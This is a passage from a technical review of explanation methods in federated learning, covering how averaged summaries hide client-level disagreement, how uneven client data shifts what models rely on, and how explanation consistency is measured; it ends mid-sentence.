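Goldstein and colleagues also found the pattern in real data from a clinical trial, in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The model predicted each patient's score on a depression scale after 15 weeks. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the prediction, but for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

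Curves may also cross because of noise. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues hid the real plot among 19 others made from simulated data without any interaction. The depression plot was easy to pick out. In a plot of wine quality against acidity, the predicted score rose with pH for strong wines and mostly fell for weak ones. These curves had looked just as interesting, but the plot was not easy to pick out. Part of the curve for weak wines also covered pH values that no weak wine in the data had.

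A federation can compute the average curve without pooling records. Each client sends its own partial dependence curve, and the server averages the curves, weighted by each client's number of records. The result is exactly the curve that the pooled records would give, for the same reason that SHAP values can be averaged. ICE plots are harder to share because they need one curve per patient. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues describe a study of mobile networks that raised privacy concerns even about partial dependence plots, because clients compute them on their own data.

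One curve per client would be a reasonable compromise and would immediately show the conflict between A and B. Secure aggregation would hide that conflict again, because the server would receive only the sum.

### Splitting the data into regions

An analyst can divide the records into a few groups in which the effect is nearly uniform, as a middle option between one average curve and thousands of individual ones. Several methods have done this since 2019. VINE and CohEx cluster similar explanations, while REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees split the data with a decision tree, so their groups are easier to describe. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods in one framework.

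One example is a model that contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is +1 or −1 equally often. The effect of x₁ in an individual record is 3x₁ when x₂ is +1 and −3x₁ when x₂ is −1, so its average effect is zero. If the records are split by x₂, the average effect within each group matches the individual effects.

The algorithm finds such groups in real data by trying many splits and keeping the one that puts the individual curves closest to their group's average curve. It then repeats the search within each group. Herbinger and colleagues applied it to hourly bicycle rentals, where the effect of the time of day peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on days off. Across three types of model, a single split left 26% to 30% of the original disagreement. Three levels of splits, which make at most eight groups, left 3% or 4%.

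They also prove a result that lets an analyst detect the problem using only model-level figures. If the features are independent, the average squared gap between a feature's individual effects with and without interactions equals the difference between two importance scores. The first score counts all the prediction variance that involves the feature, and the second counts only the variance due to the feature alone. In the example above, if x₁ has a variance of 1, the scores are 9 and 0. A large difference suggests that the average curve describes few individual records.

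The method works best when effects change abruptly, and smooth changes can require many groups. It is also harder to use in a federation. The calculation combines one record's value for a feature with the remaining values in every other record, so hospitals couldn't run it across the whole federation without pooling their data. If clients A and B each ran it alone, they would find nothing to split, because the feature has the same effect for all patients within each hospital.

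Another option is to treat each client as a region. *FLEX* (2025) measures a feature's importance by how often it changes in counterfactual versions of the inputs, then correlates the counts within a region with the overall counts. An operator could compute this correlation for each client. But the counts don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so clients A and B could both have a perfect correlation even if furosemide has opposite effects at the two.

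When a summary and an individual explanation conflict, the summary isn't always the one at fault. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses only x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative, and only x₃ and x₄ when it is positive. For a record with a negative x₆, the model ignores x₃, but SHAP usually gives x₃ a nonzero attribution. In half of all orderings SHAP reveals x₃ before x₆, so some of the hybrid records still have a positive x₆. With independent features, the attribution works out as

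φ₃ = ½ · P(x₆ > 0) · a₃ · (x₃ − μ₃)

where a₃ is the weight of x₃ in the part of the model that uses it. If x₆ is positive in 90% of a client's background records, x₃ receives 45% of what it would get in a purely linear model. At a client where the share is 10%, it receives 5%.

Amoukou and Brunel therefore replace the individual attribution with a regional one. For each feature, they train a model without it and measure how much worse the prediction for each record becomes. They then group records with similar losses and give each record its group's average. Measuring the losses requires the true outcomes. A hospital won't yet have the outcome for a newly admitted patient, but it can assign the patient to an existing group.

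### Merging the clients' rules

Clients can also explain their models with rules, such as "if the patient is 50 or over, the risk is high". A rule contains the conditions under which it applies, which an average discards. Haffar, Naretto and colleagues (2024), in *GLOR-FLEX*, build a model-level explanation out of clients' rules in five steps:

1. The clients train a shared model with a variant of federated learning in which each client also keeps the model that performs best on its own data, and may train it further at the end.
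2. Each client trains a decision tree to imitate its own model. It limits the depth of the tree so that the rules reveal less about individual records.
3. It turns every path through the tree into a rule and sends the rules to the server.
4. It fits a statistical model to its data, draws 1,000 synthetic records from it and sends these too, because the server has no data on which to test the rules.
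5. The server merges all the rules into one set.

For the last step, the server uses *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021), which repeatedly merges the two sets of rules that cover the most similar records. It keeps the merged set if this improves a score that rewards short rules and fidelity, the share of the model's predictions that the rules reproduce.

If two rules lead to the same outcome, the server relaxes their conditions until one rule covers both. In an example from Setzu and colleagues, one rule denies a loan to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another denies it to anyone aged 40 or over. The merged rule denies it to anyone aged 40 or over and drops the condition about the job.

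If two rules conflict, the server keeps the one with the higher fidelity and narrows the other until they no longer overlap. Suppose client A's rule is "50 or over: high risk" and client B's is "40 or over and on furosemide: low risk". If A's rule has the higher fidelity, the server narrows B's to "40 to 49 and on furosemide: low risk". A 60-year-old on furosemide at client B now falls under A's rule, and nothing in the final set shows that B's model would have predicted low risk. If a patient still falls under several conflicting rules at the end, the most accurate one applies.

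Small clients have some protection because every client contributes 1,000 synthetic records, whatever its size. Client B holds only a tenth of the real data but would supply half of the records the server uses to test the rules.

Haffar and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with four clients. In the uneven version, each client had 80% of its records from one class and 20% from the other. The clients' trees reproduced between 88% and 99% of their own models' predictions. At the lowest filter setting the paper recommends, the merged rules reproduced 85% of the shared model's predictions on census data, 77% on body-sensor data and 92% on synthetic data.

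These scores don't measure how often the merged rules contradict a client's model, because Haffar and colleagues compare the rules only with the shared model. On the uneven sensor data, the client models were 99% accurate and the shared model was 68% accurate, so rules that matched the shared model perfectly would contradict the clients' models in roughly a third of cases.

Fidelity can also miss how much the merged rules have lost. On the same data, the strictest filter cut the rules for one of the two classes from 1,111 to one, yet fidelity was 76% both before and after. Even at the recommended setting, the summary had 1,452 rules with about eight conditions each. In the even version of the experiment, the server got a much shorter summary, about 30 rules per dataset, by training one tree on the clients' synthetic data, but fidelity was only 64% to 88%.

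*Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) describes another way to resolve conflicts. In its example, one client identifies the black-footed albatross by its black wings and another by its grey wings. The server either keeps one rule or joins them with "or", and it adds a rule only if this improves accuracy on the server's own validation data. "Black or grey" preserves both clients' evidence but not which client it came from. If the validation data resemble one client's data, a rule that helps only the other client may never be added. *LR-XFL* (2023), an earlier system of this kind, also discards the rules of any client whose model falls below an accuracy threshold.

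*ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small number of instance-level explanations to represent the whole model instead of merging them, so each selected explanation keeps its direction. A small selection could still leave out client B.

One clear advantage of rules over averages is that the server can detect a conflict before resolving it. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues mention a federated system of fuzzy rules in which the server finds and reconciles conflicts between clients this way. If a server logged every such conflict, it would have a list of where its clients disagree.

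### When lost detail changes a decision

Most of this loss is harmless. If the published list and one patient's explanation rank creatinine and furosemide differently, the doctor will look at the patient's explanation anyway. A summary that gives the right direction but the wrong size will also rarely mislead anyone. The loss becomes a problem when someone acts on the summary and would have acted differently on the individual explanation.

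In the depression trial, the individual curves show an advantage of up to 3 points for either therapy or paroxetine, which Goldstein and colleagues consider highly clinically significant. A clinician who saw only the flat average would treat the two as interchangeable. The model explained only about 40% of the variation in scores, even on its training data, so its predictions for individuals are worth investigating but should not yet guide prescriptions.

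At client B, a doctor who has read that furosemide raises the predicted risk by 0.8 points might see it lower a patient's score, assume the model has made a mistake, and override a correct prediction. A doctor who knows that summaries hide exceptions might make the opposite error and accept a reversed effect that comes from a fault or a backdoor. Averaging dilutes these effects in the same way as it dilutes those for client B's patients.

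As a simple check, each client could count the patients whose effect is large enough to matter and has the opposite sign to the published summary. Client A would report 0% and client B 100%. Each hospital would share only a count, which reveals far less than individual curves do. Under secure aggregation, the server would receive only the overall figure of 10%, which shows that the summary is wrong for some patients but not that they are all at one hospital.

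## Does uneven client data change what the model relies on?

Uneven data can change the models. Client models then rely on different evidence from each other, and the shared model may rely on different evidence from a model trained on the pooled data. Explanations can also disagree when every client runs the same model.

### How client models drift apart

If the clients' data differ, their copies of the model move in different directions during a round, which researchers call client drift.

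Suppose a model has a single weight, w, for furosemide, and clients A and B hold equal amounts of data. A weight of 0 fits client A's patients best, and a weight of 2 fits client B's. Furosemide doses vary more at client B, so the same error in the weight adds three times as much loss there. The two losses could be ½w² for client A and 1.5(w − 2)² for client B. The best weight on the pooled data is 1.5.

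If each client trains until its own loss stops falling, the server receives 0 and 2 and averages them to 1. Both clients start the next round from 1 and return 0 and 2 again, so FedAvg stays at 1 however many rounds it runs. The shared model relies on furosemide a third less than a centrally trained model would, so its SHAP attributions for the drug are a third smaller even against the same background. If the clients took only one small step per round, the average would approach 1.5 but would need many more rounds.

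*WHERE to Generate Matters* (2026) gives the term that represents these differences in the mathematics of FedAvg's convergence:

Γ = Σ pₖ ‖∇Fₖ − ∇F‖²

Here pₖ is client k's share of the data, ∇Fₖ is the gradient of its loss, and ∇F is the gradient of the pooled loss. In the furosemide example, the clients' gradients at w = 1.5 are +1.5 and −1.5. They cancel out, so the pooled gradient is zero, but Γ is 2.25. Local training would immediately move both clients away from w = 1.5, even though it is the best shared weight.

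*SCAFFOLD* (2019) proved that client drift can make FedAvg slower than ordinary training even if every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step. It corrects for this drift by estimating the directions in which the whole federation and each client are moving, then adjusting each client's updates by the difference.

Label skew makes drift worse in classifiers because most of them convert class scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the classes compete. A client with no cat photos can reduce its error by lowering the "cat" score for every image. *OvA-LP* (2025) argues that this competition also makes the updates noisier, and that a better averaging rule can't fundamentally solve the problem because the damage happens while the clients train.

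### What averaging does to circuits

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* examines how uneven client data affects the internals of small image classifiers. In the main experiment, ten clients trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, making five passes over their data in each round. The server gave every client equal weight.

To find the circuit for a class, the researchers froze a trained model and attached an on-off switch to each channel (the output of one filter). An optimisation procedure then switched off as many channels as it could while keeping the predictions correct. They used the same balanced pool of images for every client, so differences between the circuits don't come from the images.

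The overlap between two clients' circuits fell from about 0.80 with IID data to about 0.45 at α = 0.05. If each circuit had 40 channels, the two would share about 25 channels instead of 36. The overlap between a client's circuit and the shared model's circuit fell from about 0.85 to 0.55.

The paper notes that, at α = 0.05, clients' circuits still resemble the shared model's more than they resemble each other's, and concludes that averaging preserves part of each client's structure. That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because an average is usually closer to its members than the members are to each other.

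The researchers also made the stronger claim that working circuits for all ten classes survive averaging, even for classes the shared model can no longer recognise. At α = 0.05, the shared model classified 43% of the test images correctly. It recognised 82% of the birds and 81% of the ships, but none of the cats or deer. Yet when the researchers switched off every channel outside the cat circuit, the remaining network classified 100% of the cats correctly. Every class scored at least 99.9% on this "sufficiency" test. The researchers concluded that the full model fails to route images through these circuits.

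However, a subnetwork that always answers "cat" would pass the same test, because the score counts only pictures of cats. Such a subnetwork could easily arise because the switches don't affect the final classification layer, so the procedure could keep channels that raise the "cat" score and remove those that raise the others. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the cat circuit labels a dog as a cat, but the tables contain only accuracy on the target class.

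They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. Accuracy was then nearly zero for nine of the ten classes. Ship accuracy fell from 81% to 0%, which shows that the circuit matters for that class. The test shows nothing about cats and deer, because the full model already recognised none of them.

### Are the features still there?

A linear probe gives better evidence. The researchers froze the shared model, discarded its final layer, and trained a new one on the features the rest of the network produces. They measured the probe's accuracy across all ten classes, so always giving the same answer would score only 10%. In a separate test, they kept the original final layer and retrained it on 200 images, 20 from each class.

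| CIFAR-10 accuracy | IID | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 68.3% | 63.8% | 55.5% | 43.1% |
| With a new final layer (probe) | 68.5% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 64.7% |
| With the final layer retrained on 200 images | 65.9% | 64.0% | 60.9% | 53.3% |

When the client data went from IID to the most uneven split, the shared model lost 25 points of accuracy and the probe lost only 4. So the features still held most of the information needed to distinguish the classes, but the final layer used it badly. This fits the account of drift above, since a client can easily lower the score of a class it never sees by changing the final layer.

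The probe somewhat overstates what a federation could recover, because the researchers trained it on the full labelled training set, which no federation has in one place. With 200 images, accuracy recovered by 10 points but remained 15 points below the IID model. A probe on an untrained network would also do better than chance, so it would have been a useful baseline.

Pruning could also have affected the results, because clients in the main experiment deleted 99.9% of their weights during training to make circuits easier to find. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with ordinary dense networks. Between IID data and α = 0.05, the overlap between clients fell from about 0.70 to 0.38, the shared model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49.9%, and the probe's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 65.8%. The overall pattern was the same, but the features degraded more. The probe's accuracy fell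 about a third as much as the shared model's, compared with about a seventh as much in the pruned networks.

The weights that Grad-CAM gives to feature maps depend on the final layer, so a badly adjusted final layer could produce a different heatmap even if the features from earlier layers were intact.

### The deepfake study

*Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* tests Grad-CAM heatmaps from a detector that distinguishes real faces from manipulated ones. The detector was trained once centrally, on all the data, and once for each of four ways of splitting the data among five clients. The paper measures faithfulness with AOPC, the average fall in the model's confidence as more of the image is masked, starting with the regions the heatmap marks as most important. It also compares the top fifth of each heatmap with the top fifth of the centralised model's heatmap for the same image.

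| Training | Accuracy | Mean AOPC | Standard deviation of AOPC | Overlap with centralised heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.3% | 0.069 | 0.308 | |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 0.301 | 0.547 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 0.283 | 0.534 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 0.056 | 0.132 |

The models at α = 1.0 and 0.5 scored higher than the centralised one, although the researchers had expected federation to make explanations less faithful. At α = 0.1, the score was slightly negative and the overlap was close to 0.11, the average for two randomly placed fifths of an image. The paper concludes that explanations hold up under moderate skew and break down past a threshold.

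The statistical evidence for this is much weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between α and the loss of faithfulness, with p < 0.001, but this is based on only four settings of α. Four results can be ranked in 24 orders, so if α had no effect, a perfect ordering in the predicted direction would still occur by chance one time in 24. The exact p-value is therefore about 0.04 one-sided, or about 0.08 two-sided.

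The error comes from the default calculation in SciPy, the statistics library that the researchers used. According to SciPy's documentation, the p-value for this correlation is accurate only with more than 500 observations. The formula in SciPy's guide *Spearman correlation coefficient* divides by zero when the correlation is perfect, so the p-value is zero even for four points. For small samples, the guide recommends a permutation test, which counts the possible orderings as above.

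The study also has only one data split and one training run per setting. Its comparisons of AOPC scores across 12,037 test images give extremely small p-values for some differences. These p-values are evidence that two particular models differ, but not that another model trained at the same α would differ in the same way. Chance affects results most when the split is very uneven. In *FedXCrop*, the crop-disease study, three splits at α = 0.1 gave accuracies of 98.1%, 98.0% and 97.2%, the largest variation of any setting.

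### Did federation really improve the heatmaps?

The deepfake researchers suggest that averaging client models may act like an ensemble and focus the shared model on real signs of manipulation. They don't claim to have settled the question, and the higher scores may not reflect better heatmaps.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that the AOPC score depends on the model as well as the explanation. In one of their examples, two linear models each have four features and the same output of 1.0. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Although both explanations are exactly right, removing the features in order of importance gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer features. On one dataset, the average maximum score was 0.3 for one of the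 language models they tested and 0.8 for another.

The deepfake experiment has a similar problem. The last of its ten masking steps turns the whole image a flat colour, so the fall in confidence at that step depends on how the model classifies a blank image, regardless of the heatmap. Two models with equally good heatmaps could therefore get different scores.

*FedXCrop* also found that federated models did better than the centralised model when the researchers deleted the regions marked as important, but worse when they started with a blurred image and restored those regions. The researchers decline to rank the models by either score, because both depend on how each model reacts to altered images. The deepfake researchers ran only a deletion test, so their ranking deserves the same caution.

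### What happened at α = 0.1

Both the explanations and the detector clearly got worse at α = 0.1. When the researchers extended training from 10 to 30 rounds, the overlap with the centralised heatmaps rose only from 0.127 to 0.132. They take this as evidence that the model had failed to converge and was not just learning slowly.

The dataset contains five manipulated videos for every real one. If the test images have about the same ratio, a detector that labeled every image fake would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 78.4% for this model. The spread of this model's AOPC scores was less than a fifth of the spread in any other setting. Its confidence that an image was fake hardly changed, whatever the researchers masked.

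At this setting, masking the regions highlighted by the heatmaps raised the model's confidence by an average of one percentage point. The paper therefore calls the heatmaps actively misleading, but such a small increase more naturally suggests that the model barely responds to the image, in which case no heatmap could be faithful. The heatmaps could still mislead an analyst, but the low accuracy would already have been a reason not to use the detector.

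The results at α = 0.3 are more relevant to a working system. Accuracy was still 94.4%, but AOPC was 0.02 below the centralised score. The paper uses this to argue that explanations can deteriorate before accuracy does. However, the difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.3 across images, and the comparison used only one model of each kind.

### Brain scans from 57 sites

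Real clients differ in more than the proportion of each class they hold. In *Exploring Explainability in Federated Learning*, Fasano, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a person's age from brain scans in OpenBHB, a public collection of scans from healthy people. They treated 57 of the collection's sites as clients. The number of scans per site varied from fewer than 30 to more than 700, and some sites covered only a narrow range of ages. For comparison, the researchers also divided the same scans into 57 groups of similar size and age distribution.

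They explained each model with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, on 757 test scans. The background was always a random sample of 200 scans from the pooled training data, so clients' own background data played no part in the disagreement.

Explanations from models trained on the real sites had almost no correlation with those from the centralised model. For models trained on the evenly mixed groups, the correlations with the centralised model were between 0.10 and 0.20. Explanations from two models trained on the mixed groups agreed better with each other, with correlations sometimes above 0.50. Models trained on the real sites were also less accurate, with average errors of 5.8 to 8.7 years, compared with 4.3 to 6.6 years for the mixed groups and 3.3 years for centralised training.

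This suggests that uneven data changes what a model relies on, but the low correlations may have other causes. Fasano and colleagues don't report a second centralised model trained from a different random start. If two centralised models trained this way had a correlation of only 0.2, the evenly mixed federated models would be no more different from the original centralised model than a retrained one would be. The comparison is also very strict, because it covers about 900,000 points in each scan. Two models could use the same part of the brain but assign importance to different points within it.

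One of their settings partly tests whether averaging caused the disagreement. Only one of the evenly mixed clients took part in each round, so the server had nothing to average. If averaging were the cause, this model should have been the closest to the centralised one, but it had the lowest correlation of the five models trained on mixed groups. That may be because it had received the equivalent of fewer than ten passes over the data.

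The models look more alike when attributions are summed by brain region. Fasano and colleagues added up the attributions within each of 68 regions and tested whether each total was related to the person's age. It was in 55 regions for the centralised model, and in between 54 and 63 for the models trained on real sites. A statistical test found no significant difference between the models in the strength of these relations, although the paper suggests that some of the federated models captured ageing better. Because SHAP attributions are additive, some regions' attributions have to follow age in any model that predicts it reasonably well.

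### Crop diseases and pre-trained models

*FedXCrop* found much closer agreement with centralised training. It divided leaf photographs from 38 classes among five clients. Accuracy was 99.4% for the centralised model, 98.8% for IID clients and 97.8% at α = 0.1. It also compared heatmaps for 380 test images, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order of importance.

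With FedAvg, the correlation between federated and centralised Grad-CAM heatmaps was 0.75 at α = 0.5 and 0.74 at α = 0.1, a difference within the margin of error. For SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

To test how much of this agreement depends on what the models learned, the researchers replaced the centralised model's final layer with a random one and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. The Grad-CAM correlation fell to 0.39, so the 0.74 correlation between the federated and centralised models is evidence of real similarity. The SmoothGrad correlation was 0.75, higher than the SmoothGrad correlation between the federated and centralised models. This check used only 40 images of apple leaves, but it suggests that SmoothGrad heatmaps mostly reflect the image and are poor evidence about the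 effect of skew.

Several differences could explain why the crop heatmaps agreed well and the brain explanations agreed badly. The crop models all started from the same weights, pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM used a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, which hides small differences. Each leaf photograph has one obvious object against a plain background, so even models that use different parts of the leaf may produce similar heatmaps. *FedXCrop* computed explanations for one run per setting and had no heatmaps from IID clients, so it can't separate the effect of skew from the effect of federation.

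If drift changes explanations, limiting drift should help preserve them. Both studies tested FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model, but neither found a consistent benefit for explanations. In the crop study, each client made only one pass over its data per round and the penalty was very small, so clients may not have drifted much and the penalty may have done little to limit that drift.

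### Gradual change or a threshold?

Across the studies, stronger skew tends to move a model's internal workings or explanations away from those of a model trained on evenly mixed or pooled data, but the size of the shift differs. Wasif and colleagues measured how far clients' explanations were from the clients' average, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. They used six datasets, with eight clients and five runs per setting. When the data went from IID to heavily skewed (α = 0.1), this distance rose on four datasets, for example from 0.020 to 0.110 on handwritten digits and from 0.003 to 0.059 on census data. It hardly changed on CIFAR-10, although accuracy fell by more than seven points, and on news articles it fell from 0.302 to 0.263.

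The evidence for a threshold comes mainly from the deepfake study, but that study's faithfulness scores don't show one. AOPC fell almost evenly, by 0.058, 0.059 and 0.060, as α dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1. Accuracy and overlap with the centralised heatmaps did change suddenly at α = 0.1. In the circuit study, the gap between the probe and the shared model on CIFAR-10 also widened steadily, from 0.2 points with IID data to 4, 11 and 22 points as α fell. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the shared model lost only two points of accuracy down to α = 0.2, then another twelve at α = 0.05.

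Most likely, skew gradually changes what models rely on, and explanations collapse when the model itself stops working. A few more runs of the deepfake experiment between α = 0.3 and 0.1 would test this. Incoherent heatmaps from a model that was still accurate would be evidence against it.

An operator shouldn't adopt the deepfake paper's advice that explanations are safe at α = 0.3 or above, because the same α can affect federations very differently. At α = 0.1, the deepfake detector failed, while the crop classifier lost less than two points of accuracy. The crop data had 38 classes, and even the most skewed client had examples of 19 of them. The deepfake data had only one real class and five kinds of manipulation, so a client could see almost nothing but one class. Accuracy for each class, compared with the score of a model that always gives the same answer, is a more direct warning that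 a heatmap may be meaningless.

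## How is explanation consistency measured?

A consistency score depends on which explanations a study compares and on the formula it uses. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* applied one formula to three comparisons between circuits. On its most uneven split (α = 0.05), a client's circuits overlapped by about 0.90 with its own from the previous round, 0.55 with the shared model's, and 0.45 with another client's. The same clients could therefore look very consistent or quite inconsistent if only one of these figures were reported.

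### Which explanations?

Studies in this field make five main comparisons:

- Two clients on one input. In *Consistent Post-Hoc Explainability in Federated Learning through Federated Fuzzy Clustering*, explanations are consistent if every client gets the same explanation for the same input, shared model and prediction.
- A client's explanation and a shared one, which may come from the shared model or from averaging the clients' explanations.
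- Individual explanations and their summary. One example is the share of patients whose furosemide effect has the opposite sign to the published figure.
- One training round and the next.
- Two explanation methods, such as SHAP and SmoothGrad, on the same prediction.

Researchers also compare federated models with centrally trained ones, which an operator can't do without the pooled data. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* repeated this comparison during training. At α = 0.3, the overlap with the centralised heatmaps rose from 0.446 after five rounds to 0.534 after ten. The federated heatmaps were becoming more similar to a fixed reference, but the overlap doesn't measure how much they changed between consecutive rounds.

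Several standard measures come from work on explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement. Of these, 21 named different top features, 19 named opposite signs and 18 named a different order among the top features. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable. SHAP values, for example, add up to a prediction, while the LIME method reports the coefficients of a simple model fitted around the input. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured agreement only on features, signs and order. Clients in a federation usually use the same explanation method, so it also makes sense to compare the sizes of their attributions.

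### Top features and signs

Suppose clients A and B explain the same patient's risk of kidney injury. All four features raise the risk, and each feature's attribution is its share of the total.

| | Creatinine | Furosemide | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Client B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Both clients put creatinine first, but they disagree about what comes second. Top-k overlap measures how many of the most important features two explanations share:

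overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| / k

Here T_A and T_B are the sets of k features with the largest absolute attributions. With k = 2, client A's set is creatinine and furosemide, and client B's is creatinine and blood pressure, so the overlap is one half. With k = 1 or k = 3, it would be 1.

The score runs from 0 to 1, but it can reach 0 only if k is at most half the number of features. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two such lists always share at least three features, so the score could not fall below 0.6.

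Intersection over union (IoU) divides by the number of features that appear in either set:

IoU = |T_A ∩ T_B| / |T_A ∪ T_B|

Intersection over union (IoU) also runs from 0 to 1, but it is lower than the overlap unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. If two sets of top-two features share one feature, the overlap is one half and the IoU is one third. *FedXCrop* reports an IoU of 0.44 to 0.46 between the most important fifth of pixels in federated and centralised Grad-CAM heatmaps, and describes this as 44 to 46 percent overlap, but two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.44 share 61% of their pixels.

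Sign agreement is the fraction of the k features that appear in both lists with the same sign. All the attributions here are positive, so sign agreement for the top two features is one half, the same as the overlap. A low score can mean that the signs conflict or just that the lists differ, so it helps to report the overlap as well.

### Order

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all M features. If dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks, and there are no ties, then

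ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [M(M² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Furosemide and blood pressure each move by one place between A and B, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Krishna and colleagues also define two simpler measures of order. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, which is five of six here. Rank agreement is the fraction of the top k features that appear at the same position in both lists. Among the top three, only creatinine has the same position in both, so the score is one third even though the lists contain the same features.

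Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked as most important in news texts. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but one pair of gradient methods shared 61% of their top words.

### Size

The Frobenius norm measures differences in the attributions themselves. For tables Φ_A and Φ_B, with one row per input and one column per feature, it is

‖Φ_A − Φ_B‖ = √[ Σᵢ Σⱼ (φᴬᵢⱼ − φᴮᵢⱼ)² ]

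The norm is 0 for identical tables and has no general maximum. For a single input, it is the straight-line distance between the two explanations, which is 0.22 for A and B. Because these attributions are positive and add up to one, the distance can't exceed √2 (about 1.41).

Ducange and colleagues warn that the norm doesn't show how different the explanations will look to a user. It grows with the number of inputs and features, and it depends on the units of the prediction. When they summarised the background data with 50 points instead of 100, the norm of the change in SHAP values was 5.4 on the snail data and 5.2 on California house prices. These norms are similar even though the house-price test set has about five times as many records. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of attributions gives a typical change of 0.10 rings on the snail data and 0.04 price units on the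 house data. These figures still aren't comparable because their units differ.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares images, including heatmaps, in small windows:

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂)] / [(μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)]

The μ terms are the average brightness of each heatmap in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and σ_AB is the covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The software averages the result over all windows. A score of 1 means identical heatmaps, and scores can fall as low as −1. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) uses SSIM to compare heatmaps from clean and attacked federated models.

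Unlike a rank correlation, SSIM is sensitive to brightness. If one heatmap is exactly half as bright as another, their rank correlation is 1, but their SSIM is about 0.64. Rescaling both heatmaps to the same range before comparing them removes this difference. SSIM doesn't apply to the four features above, because features such as creatinine and age have no position in an image.

Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the shares of attribution as probability distributions. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is an average of the log ratios between two distributions:

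KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

KL(P‖Q) has two awkward properties. It becomes infinite if Q gives no weight to a feature that P uses, and it changes when P and Q swap places. For the example, it is 0.122 from A to B and 0.126 from B to A. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for explanations with no features in common. Between A and B it is 0.030, or 4% of the maximum. Some software reports the square root instead, which would be 0.17 here, so a score is hard to interpret unless the study gives its formula.

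### How the verdict depends on the measure

Suppose a third client, C, assigns shares of 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.15 to the four features. An operator wants to know whether B or C disagrees more with A.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Further from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature | Same | Same | Neither |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Top-2 IoU | 0.33 | 1.00 | B |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
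| Straight-line distance | 0.22 | 0.25 | C |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.030 | 0.035 | C |

Clients A and C rank the features in the same order, but A attributes half of the risk to creatinine, while C spreads the risk fairly evenly across the features. Rank measures don't capture that difference. Jensen–Shannon divergence does, but it barely reflects the disagreement between A and B about the second most important feature. The overlap is more relevant if a doctor will read only the top two features, and the distance or divergence is more relevant if the server will combine the attributions numerically.

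Signs can matter even more. Suppose B's four attributions had the same sizes but were all negative, so that every feature lowered the predicted risk. Top-2 overlap would still be one half and Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.030, because both ignore signs. Sign agreement would fall to 0, and the straight-line distance would rise from 0.22 to 1.15. The rank correlation would be 0.8 if the analyst ranked the features by size and −0.8 if by signed value. The clients with the youngest and oldest snails disagreed in this way.

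The choice of features also affects the consistency score. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and SHAP when both scored regions of photographs. For two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Because the methods also differed, feature size may explain only part of the gap. Still, a consistency score for pixels shouldn't be compared directly with one for regions.

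### The Explanation Drift Index

Wasif and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence to evaluate xFedAlign, their system for making clients' explanations agree. Wasif and colleagues drop the signs from each explanation and rescale it to add up to one. Each client then averages the explanations for a class over its own data. The Explanation Drift Index (EDI) is the average divergence between these client summaries and a reference:

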